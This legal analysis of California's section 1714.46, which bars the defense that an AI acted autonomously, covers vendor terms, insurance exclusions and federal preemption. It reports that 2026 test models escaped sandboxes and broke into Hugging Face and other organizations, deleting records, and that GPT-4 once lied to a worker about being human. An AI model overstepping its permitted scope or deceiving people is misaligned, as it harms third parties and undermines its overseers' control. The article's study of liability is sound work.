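On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain them) and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions. According to OpenAI, quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the models went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" without human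 direction.

Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its own models had entered the systems of three organizations. It later found a fourth case. Each time, the model was assigned to break into a fictional target as an exercise and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later described the models' conduct as reckless and their reasoning as biased toward treating real systems as simulated. It also reported that it found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond the exercises, which would make a frolic argument difficult.

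Any of the organizations could sue the laboratory concerned. Because the laboratory both developed and used the AI, it could not use the defense that the models broke in on their own. It could still argue that its containment met the standards of the time and that an escape of this kind was unforeseeable. It could also blame others. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a specialist company called Irregular ran the environment in Anthropic's first three cases. A jury might assign Irregular part of the fault, and an organization that left credentials exposed might have to bear some of its own loss.

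The limit on purely financial claims would also matter here, because the cost of investigating a break-in is a financial loss. One of Anthropic's models deleted records, which comes closer to property damage, but courts might disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The state's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, avoids that problem by letting a computer's owner sue for losses from unauthorized access, but its main offenses require that the defendant acted knowingly.

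### The lawsuits over the break-ins

Hugging Face had the strongest claim but has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to do so, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Instead, he asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million, as The Next Web reported in *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that had not been hacked, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses the company of violating the computer crime statute and cites section 1714.46 to counter in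 advance the argument that the agents did the hacking. The complaint is at least the third against OpenAI to rely on the section.

LASST does not own the computers, so it cannot sue under the computer crime statute. It sues instead under the state's unfair competition law, which treats a business's violation of almost any other law as an unfair practice. That law does not provide for damages, so LASST asks for an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission, whether directly or through AI agents. The order would add little to what the statute already prohibits, but OpenAI would face penalties for contempt if it disobeyed.

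To sue, LASST must have lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), so this part of the case may well survive.

Relying on section 1714.46 is harder because the words "to the plaintiff" mean LASST would have to persuade a judge that staff time spent on a break-in at another organization is a harm the agents caused to LASST. Even then, the section does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST's allegations about dates are more useful for showing that. It alleges that agents had already reached the internet in May, that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July, and that the company resumed the tests on 7 July, three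 days before the agents began to break into Hugging Face. If LASST can show that people at OpenAI understood what had happened before they restarted the tests, it will not matter much how independently the agents behaved. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* likewise presents the company's knowledge as the center of the case.

OpenAI called the break-in serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

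LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is also one of the lawyers in a suit that four other nonprofits filed in November against five AI companies. In the complaint, Platkin LLP and its co-counsel allege that several of the companies were investigating what turned out to be thousands of similar loss-of-control events. As of early December 2026, no organization whose systems the models had entered appears to have sued for its own losses. Such a suit would test section 1714.46 more directly, since nobody could dispute that the AI had harmed the plaintiff. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

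### Yao's three types of interaction

In June 2026 Yao proposed a method for deciding who should have prevented an agent's harmful step. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action in terms of plans that people form and stick to over time. Yao argues that AI systems appear to share plans with people as colleagues do, and that users supervise them less as a result, though Yao does not think they actually share plans. Yao concludes that a court should look for the moment when the agent's steps departed from the plan the user had authorized.

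Yao distinguishes tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, and matches each to a branch of existing law. Collaborative planning takes two forms, depending on whether the person or the AI sets the direction.

| Type of interaction | Example | Who is responsible, according to Yao | How well it fits California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A person controls every step, as with a search engine | The maker, if the tool is defective | Well |
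| Collaboration in which the AI pursues a person's goal | The Davos agent | The developer or deployer, if it let the agent make large commitments unchecked; partly the user, if the user knowingly gave it that power | Well for physical harm, poorly for purely financial loss |
| Collaboration in which a person follows the AI's advice | Lawyers who filed court cases that ChatGPT had invented | The developer, if the product hid its uncertainty; the professional, if it gave clear warnings | Fairly well |
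| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm unprompted | The developer, under strict product liability | Only if the chatbot is a product |

To classify a case, a court would ask four questions about the harmful step. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a recorded chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? And did the agent take a high-risk action, such as an irreversible or legally significant one, without asking for confirmation?

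A single incident can change type as it unfolds. In Yao's view, the coding agent was collaborating while it looked for bugs and moved toward drift when it wrote the attack. When it published the attack without review, the question became why its design or its operator had allowed it to.

The scheme conflicts with section 1714.46 on one point. Yao treats drift as a frolic by the machine and concludes that the user's liability "detaches entirely". In California, the operator of the coding agent could not win by proving that the agent had drifted, because that is the autonomy defense. The same applies to Yao's comparison of some agents to independent contractors, whose clients are generally not liable for the methods the contractors choose. But the operator could still use the same facts to show that a careful person would not have expected the agent to drift. Yao's questions are therefore better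 suited to deciding whether someone was negligent than to exempting a whole class of defendants from liability.

Drift also leads to strict product liability in Yao's scheme, but that rule covers only physical injury and property damage. Shambaugh suffered neither, so treating his case as drift would leave him with a claim against the developer that California does not recognize.

### The interaction log as evidence

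Yao's method depends on the interaction log, a timestamped record of what the user asked, what the agent wrote and did, and what anyone approved. In the Davos case, the log would show whether Heyneman mentioned a budget and whether Tasklet asked him to confirm the sponsorship.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* is more pessimistic, arguing that human and machine contributions are often too entangled to separate. It recommends strict or no-fault compensation schemes in place of arguments about causation. California would need new legislation to adopt such a scheme, because section 1714.46 creates no liability of its own. The test intrusions also suggest that the paper is too pessimistic, since investigators reconstructed long sequences of actions from the records and could identify quite precisely where the models had left the boundaries of the exercise.

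The intrusions revealed two other weaknesses in relying on logs. First, the party that caused the harm usually holds the records. Lowenstein Sandler notes that some of the organizations Anthropic's models had entered learned of it only when the company told them, months after the earliest activity. The firm warns that logs no one checks only help reconstruct events afterward. Second, a search of the logs can be incomplete. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included the fourth intrusion. Yao proposes holding missing or selective logs against whoever controlled them, if necessary by shifting the burden of proof. California jurors may already draw an unfavorable conclusion when a party deliberately suppresses evidence, but shifting the burden because a company recorded too little would go considerably further.

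Logs are also better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. In July Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, a claim that appeared repeatedly in their written reasoning. In September the company withdrew that explanation as too confident. When its researchers replayed part of one incident and edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible, the model still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous. A court that sorted cases by an agent's stated goals could repeat Anthropic's mistake, so it would do better to rely on the recorded actions and permissions.

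### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. Under the "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer would have to build an agent that does four things:

- It describes any high-risk action, such as a large payment, and gets the user's approval first.
- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing what the user wants.
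- It keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

The standard's name is slightly misleading because the standard applies to the developer's design rather than the agent's conduct. It is therefore compatible with California negligence law, in which only a person can be careless. No court has adopted the standard, but a plaintiff's expert could use it to describe what a careful company would have done.

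Parts of this standard already exist. Yao points out that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can require approval before they run commands or reach the network. These checks guard against technical damage, and Yao wants similar ones before an agent signs a contract or publishes a claim about a real person. Such a check would probably have prevented both the Davos sponsorship and the attack on Shambaugh if the user had read the request before approving it. Yao concedes that people may get used to clicking "yes" and that nobody has tested the standard.

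Many users will switch the checks off. If they do so knowingly, Yao would let the developer argue that they accepted the risk, and section 1714.46 permits this as another affirmative defense. The argument works only against users who accepted the risk, so it would not work against Shambaugh, who never agreed to let anyone's agent write about him unsupervised.

### Foreseeable in general, unforeseen in particular

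Probably nobody at Shortwave predicted a sponsorship deal in Davos. Some scholars, including Anat Lior, argue that this should not matter because this general kind of failure is foreseeable. California's rule that only the general character of an event must be foreseeable also supports this view.

The argument gets stronger every year as the public record grows. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website, and told the worker it was a person with poor eyesight. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier model reports described milder forms of the recklessness behind its 2026 intrusions. A plaintiff would quote that admission, and the company would reply that its testing before release had given no sign of anything so severe.

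If a court found harm foreseeable just because AI agents sometimes cause harm, every injury involving an agent would be foreseeable, and a defendant's right to present evidence on foreseeability would be useless. A more useful description of the risk would specify the agent's powers and the kind of harm they make likely. An agent that can send messages and negotiate may agree to a bad bargain, and one that can publish may defame someone. It would be much harder to foresee that a bug-fixing agent with no access to money would run up a debt.

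Even then, Yao replies to these scholars, foreseeability does not settle how to divide the loss. Heyneman and Shortwave could both have foreseen that an unsupervised agent might overspend. If both were careless, a jury could not use foreseeability to choose between a 20% share and an 80% share. Yao would look instead at who controlled the agent's methods and who could have blocked the harmful step. For Davos, Shortwave would be mainly responsible if Tasklet had no spending limit, and Heyneman would be if he had turned one off. For the coding agent, the operator would be mainly responsible, having set the permissions and told the agent not to ask. Responsibility is simpler to assign for the test intrusions, because each laboratory was both the developer and the user of its models.

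## What lawyers advise on contracts, records and insurance

Most published legal advice on section 1714.46 is about deciding by contract, before anyone is hurt, who will pay if a company's AI system causes harm, and about keeping the records the company would need to defend itself. Baker Botts gives the fullest advice in a January 2026 article, which recommends that in-house lawyers vet AI vendors, document how their companies deploy AI, and allocate responsibility clearly in contracts. A LexBlog post by the law firm Bradley has one line on the subject, advising companies to consider how their agreements allocate liability.

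Section 1714.46 does not mention contracts, records or insurance, so it requires none of these measures. Losing the autonomy defense makes a company's other protections somewhat more valuable, but the defense was always weak. So a company that needs a better contract now probably needed one in 2025 too.

### What AI vendors promise

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually including legal costs. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, and a warranty is a promise that a product will meet a stated standard. A business that buys AI wants a broad indemnity, a high cap and a strong warranty from its vendor. Standard terms, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, offer little of this.

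| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor will cover | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| What the customer must cover | Claims related to its own application, its content or its breach of the agreement | Claims related to its data or to prohibited uses |
| Cap on other liability | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
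| Warranty of performance | The service will match its documentation | None ("as is") |

Neither vendor promises to cover a claim for bodily injury. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information and use their own professional judgment. A vendor could quote such a clause to argue that the deployer was at fault, an argument that subdivision (c) allows. An injured person could also quote it as evidence that the deployer knew the output needed checking.

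Few customers can negotiate much better terms. Even large companies say they accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of vendors sell the most advanced models, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### One claim, from the customer to the vendor

A pool supply shop pays a vendor $30,000 a year for the model behind its customer service chatbot. The chatbot tells a customer that she can mix two cleaning products, and the resulting chlorine gas damages her lungs. She sues the shop and the vendor for negligence. Jurors set her economic losses at $300,000 and her non-economic losses at $200,000. They put 60% of the fault on the shop, which never tested the chatbot on questions about chemicals, and 40% on the vendor, which had ignored reports of the same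 error.

The shop can't argue that the chatbot gave the advice on its own, even though the shop had no way to inspect the model. It can blame the vendor, but this reduces only the non-economic damages it owes. The customer can collect all her economic losses and 60% of her non-economic damages from the shop, a total of $420,000. The vendor pays her the remaining $80,000.

Without a contract, the shop could then recover $120,000 from the vendor, or 40% of the economic losses. With a cap like Anthropic's, which extends to negligence and strict product liability, it would recover at most $30,000. The shop would then bear $390,000, or 78% of the loss, despite being 60% at fault. It might recover nothing, because both vendors' terms also exclude "consequential" damages, and a vendor could argue that this exclusion covers a payment to an injured third party.

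Under OpenAI's terms, the shop might owe still more. The chatbot is the shop's own application, so the vendor could ask the shop to repay the $80,000 and the vendor's legal fees, and the cap does not limit that indemnity. The shop would have a good defense, because under decisions such as *MacDonald & Kruse v. San Jose Steel* (1972), California courts generally do not read an indemnity to cover the protected party's own active negligence unless the contract makes that clear. Ignoring reports of a dangerous error probably counts as active negligence.

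California law also restricts the caps. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. But both vendors require arbitration, so the shop would have to make these arguments there while the customer's suit goes ahead in court. An arbitrator might divide the fault differently from the jury.

Baker Botts is therefore right to tell deployers to review their indemnities and caps. But most of the shop's loss comes from joint liability and the cap, and section 1714.46 created neither. The section only removes the shop's slim chance of persuading jurors to blame the chatbot alone. It probably also stops the vendor from blaming the model if the shop sues, although the vendor could dispute whether the shop's loss counts as harm that the AI caused.

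The liability caps in these contracts protect companies that build AI less than they appear to, because a cap does not bind an injured person who never agreed to it. CSIS presents *Mobley v. Workday* as a test of suing the deployer instead of the developer, but Workday supplied the software.

### Records that support the remaining defenses

The advice on records follows more directly from the statute. To present the evidence that subdivision (c) protects, a company must have kept it. Baker Botts lists four kinds of record that many organizations do not keep, each of which can also help the plaintiff.

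| Record | How it can help the defendant | How it can help the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The company looked for this kind of failure and did not find it | The company found the failure and released the system anyway |
| Monitoring logs | The system never gave the answer alleged, or had no history of such errors | Earlier complaints had warned the company |
| Evidence of human review | A trained person checked high-stakes decisions | Reviewers approved nearly everything within seconds |
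| Update history | Another company's change introduced the fault | The company removed a safeguard shortly before the accident |

Accurate records would have badly hurt XYZ Corp., the navigation company in the California Legislature's analysis, by showing that it skipped recommended tests to save money. The company could not have kept them from the pedestrian, because each side in a California lawsuit can demand the other's relevant documents, and sending routine test results to a lawyer does not make them confidential. Keeping no records would be a poor solution, because the company would then have little except its employees' memories to show that it had been careful.

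Under section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. A developer that retrains its model after an injury should therefore expect jurors in a design defect case to hear about it. It should still fix the model, because leaving a known danger in place would be much harder to defend after a second injury.

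Developers have a particular reason to record their design choices, because they have the burden of proof under the risk-benefit test and missing records hurt them more than the plaintiff. A deployer facing a negligence claim does not have that burden. Its most useful records cover its own decisions, such as why it chose the vendor, which tasks it gave the system, and who reviewed the results.

A deployer may depend on its vendor for the rest. OpenAI promises customers a copy of its security audits once a year on request, but the pool shop would learn little from them about how the model answers questions on chemicals. Under the same agreement, OpenAI will generally delete a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends. An injured adult in California normally has two years to sue, so a shop that changes vendors without saving its own logs could lose the only record of the chatbot's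 answers to her.

A company may still show that its AI system departed from a careful design, because this bears on whether the company was careless and what it could have foreseen. The argument is riskier in a product liability case, where a departure from the intended design may itself be a defect. *Looking ahead to 2026*, a summary by the law firm Olshan, says a defendant can no longer avoid liability by claiming that the AI acted "in a manner it was not designed for". That statement is too broad and could lead a company to undervalue its design records.

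### Insurers and AI exclusions

Many businesses expect their commercial general liability policy to pay when they injure a customer. The policy typically covers bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation, and pays for the company's lawyers. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so insurers often covered AI losses without having priced them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and explains that it worried insurers because one fault could produce thousands of identical claims at once. For example, a badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line could pass a whole run of defective goods.

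In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08, also titled *Exclusion* (2025), applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

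The forms define generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". This is narrower than the definition in section 1714.46. The pool shop's chatbot clearly fits the forms' definition. A delivery robot's navigation system and the vision system in Lyons's example might not, unless a court treats a steering command or a pass mark as a "response".

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the insurance agents' association Big "I", quotes Berkley's exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Under that wording, an accusation that AI was involved may be enough for the insurer to refuse cover.

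The number of policies that now contain an AI exclusion is uncertain. State regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, according to press reports cited by CSIS. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had the most approvals, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states. But these are records of filings with regulators, and one filing could apply to thousands of policies or to none. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use exclusions but said it had no current plans to do so. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected insurers to use the exclusions they file, though how widely may not be clear until policies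 come up for renewal.

If the shop's policy includes CG 40 47, its insurer will probably refuse to pay the $390,000 or to provide a lawyer. Section 1714.46 doesn't help the shop, because the insurer can rely on the policy's wording without claiming that the chatbot acted on its own. The shop could dispute the meaning of "arising out of". In *Acceptance Insurance Co. v. Syufy Enterprises* (1999), a California appeal court held that this phrase requires only a minimal causal connection, but that case concerned a clause granting cover, and courts usually read exclusions narrowly. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

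Insurers filed the exclusions across the country, mostly in states without a law like AB 316, so they are not a response to it. The advice is still useful in California. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* notes that a gap in cover can affect compliance with contracts as well as claims, because many customers require suppliers to be insured. Fenwick notes that other policies, such as cyber insurance for data breaches and technology errors and omissions insurance for faulty software, have covered some AI losses. Policyholders should therefore check all their policies before each renewal.

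### Separate cover for buyers and builders

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Testudo, which works with the Lloyd's of London market, designed its policy for businesses that use a vendor's generative AI, and the policy covers bodily injury. According to Big "I", Testudo would not at first insure companies that develop models, sell them as a service or customize them. AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. The pool shop would be a candidate for Testudo's policy but not for AXA XL's.

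Insurance limits are low relative to the needs of the largest companies. CSIS reports that one specialist insurer, Armilla, covers at most $25 million per customer, and another at most $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, against claims that run into the billions. For small businesses, the greater problem may be finding cover at all. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, to replace the excluded cover. In Britain, by contrast, some insurers have begun to write AI cover expressly into major commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

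In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting insurance exclusions for agentic AI. CSIS cites advice that companies using AI agents check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

### Guidance for plaintiffs

Searches in early December 2026 found no guide to section 1714.46 from a law firm that represents injured people. The closest document is the letter to Newsom from the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego. In it, the institute argues for the bill but does not explain how to choose a defendant or what to put in the complaint.

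The lawyers for Michael Lines and Kristie Carrier quoted the section in their complaints against OpenAI. Quoting it carries little risk for a plaintiff when the defendant is a rich developer. It could backfire against a small deployer, because a California insurer decides whether to defend its customer partly by reading the complaint, and a complaint that is all about AI could lead the insurer to apply an exclusion.

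The pool shop's customer might do better to include in her claim any human carelessness she can prove, such as a clerk selling her the two products together without a warning. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), the California Supreme Court made an insurer pay when two independent acts of carelessness, one covered and one excluded, together caused an injury. She can also demand a copy of the shop's insurance policy early in the case, under section 2017.210 of the Code of Civil Procedure. If the policy contains an AI exclusion and the shop has few assets, her claim against the vendor becomes much more important.

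## Federal law and the same excuse in other jurisdictions

Companies that rewrite their contracts because of section 1714.46 are assuming that it will stay in force. Congress could override it, and the Trump administration has opposed many state AI laws since December 2025. A company that operates outside California may be able to use the autonomy defense in some places but not others.

### How federal law could displace the section

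Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find implied preemption if Congress has left the states no room to regulate a field, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law would obstruct a federal purpose.

Courts are reluctant to find that Congress meant to displace tort law, which is traditionally left to the states. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld an award under Vermont law to a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, even though federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label.

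When Congress expressly preempts state law, its choice of words can determine whether common-law claims survive. A federal boating statute barred certain state "laws or regulations" on equipment, and in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Supreme Court held that this did not stop a common-law suit over a missing propeller guard. A medical device statute barred state "requirements", and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the court held that the word covered negligence and strict liability claims.

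Section 1714.46 is therefore more exposed to federal preemption than the tort law around it, because it is a statute that names AI. A federal ban on state AI laws could preempt it without affecting negligence law. The pedestrian hit by the delivery robot could then still sue. The robotics company could plead the autonomy defense again, though it would be as unlikely to succeed as it was before 2026. The pedestrian would lose far more if Congress preempted her negligence claim.

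### The executive branch's campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so section 1714.46 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

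The order also called for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and the states' own use of AI. Tort law is not among the named exceptions, though the list is open-ended.

So far the administration has concentrated on laws about what AI systems produce. A federal proposal in July 2026 singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August the Justice Department supported Elon Musk's xAI in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). xAI argues that the ban violates the First Amendment. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI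 had waited three months to sue, and that the company has appealed.

That argument would be hard to use against section 1714.46, which does not restrict what an AI system may generate. The task force could instead argue that the section burdens interstate commerce. But the section treats California and out-of-state companies alike, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that put much heavier burdens on out-of-state farmers.

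The administration also has a political reason to leave the section alone. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. Their approach works only if courts can hold someone responsible when an AI system causes harm. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who that should be or how careful developers must be. Section 1714.46 does not answer either question.

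### Bills that would override state law

Congress came closest to displacing AB 316 in May 2025, before California had passed it, when the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The text listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI systems, unless a general law treated comparable technology the same way. A rule that applies only to AI would have had trouble meeting that condition. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

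In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed with a narrower proposal, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as a discussion draft. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that most deployers fall outside the draft's direct scope.

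A developer could argue that section 1714.46 targets development because it applies to anyone who "developed" an AI system. The argument is weak because the section sets no rule for building a model, applies equally to a hospital that only uses one, and matters only after someone alleges harm. If a court accepted the argument, it might set the section aside for developers alone. The robotics company could then use the defense that the robot acted on its own, while the grocer that used the robot still could not.

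Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026, would be less of a threat. It would impose a federal duty of care on developers and deployers and preempt some state AI rules, but it would let states provide greater protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft's savings clause, which lists the state laws it leaves in place, may preserve a good deal of generally applicable state law. Section 1714.46 applies to every industry and type of claim but only to AI, so lawyers could dispute whether it is "generally applicable." Even a savings clause may not protect a state law that conflicts with federal policy. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that one did not save a suit over a missing airbag, because the suit conflicted with federal safety policy.

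Another federal framework, summarized by The Fulcrum, would let states keep enforcing laws that protect children, consumers and public safety. But it would shield developers from liability when a third party misuses their tools. That shield would affect plaintiffs more than losing section 1714.46 would, because it could defeat a claim against a developer that had carelessly ignored the danger of misuse.

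In September 2026, senators were discussing a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to design against catastrophic risks. The most influential negotiators were Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

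Section 1714.46 would survive in nearly every case if the senators override only state rules on catastrophic risk, but it probably would not if they override all state laws about AI without exempting tort law. Injured people would also receive no compensation under a duty that only the commerce secretary can enforce.

### The Senate's debate on liability

Break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 led a Senate subcommittee to hold a hearing on 30 September about agents that hack other organizations' systems. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, proposed the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

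Taken literally, that is strict liability, but Hawley's own bill would require proof of recklessness. He and Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced it, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. A company that skipped a test without thinking about the danger might be negligent in California but not reckless under the bill. Plaintiffs would benefit if the bill added a federal claim to their existing ones, and lose if it replaced them.

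Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law was flexible enough to apply to AI. But he warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Hawley also sponsored the AI LEAD Act of 2025 with Democrat Dick Durbin. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. This classification would settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product, at least for the federal claim.

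The bill is more lenient toward deployers than section 1714.46. A deployer could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The pool supply shop whose chatbot gave dangerous advice might then avoid paying for most of the customer's losses. The bill would also apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even over earlier harm (Senate Judiciary Committee, section-by-section summary). This could help families whose relatives died in 2025, whereas section 1714.46 probably does not apply to those deaths.

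States could keep stronger protections that fit the Act's principles of "harm prevention, accountability, and transparency", as quoted in Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Section 1714.46 should survive because barring the defense that an AI acted on its own easily fits the principle of accountability.

On 7 October 2026 Trahan, who had co-written the June draft limiting state laws, released her own liability draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when the developers' agents cause harm. Third parties have the least protection now, since they have no contract with the developer and never chose to use its product.

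None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. For now, people harmed by AI mostly have to rely on existing law (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

### Four other approaches

Legislators elsewhere have dealt with the excuse in different ways, and some have left it available.

| Place | What the defendant may not argue | What the other side must still prove |
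|---|---|---|
| California | The AI caused the harm autonomously | Every element of the claim, such as carelessness or a defect |
| Utah | Generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act | A violation of a consumer protection statute |
| Texas | Its AI law contains no similar ban | That the company intended a prohibited result |
| Colorado | Its rule on dividing fault contains no similar ban | Unlawful discrimination |
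| European Union | The product's unexpected behavior excuses the manufacturer | A defect, damage and a causal link, with some help from presumptions |

**Utah** acted first. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024, a few months after the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It bars a business accused of violating a consumer protection statute from defending itself by saying that generative AI made the statement, committed the act or helped with the violation. The legislature revised the law in 2025 but kept this rule.

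Utah's rule applies even if the business doesn't claim that the AI was autonomous, so it bars more versions of the excuse than California's does. But it covers far fewer cases. It applies only to generative AI, which excludes a delivery robot's navigation system, and only to statutes enforced by the state's consumer protection division. It also leaves the requirements of each statute unchanged. Utah's main law on deceptive sales practices generally requires that the seller acted knowingly or intentionally. A Utah car dealer whose chatbot invented a van's history could still deny knowing what the chatbot had said, much as a California dealer could in a fraud case.

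The **Texas** Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on the same day as AB 316. Baker Botts contrasts the two laws, noting that the Texas act emphasizes intentional misconduct. For example, the Texas act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first.

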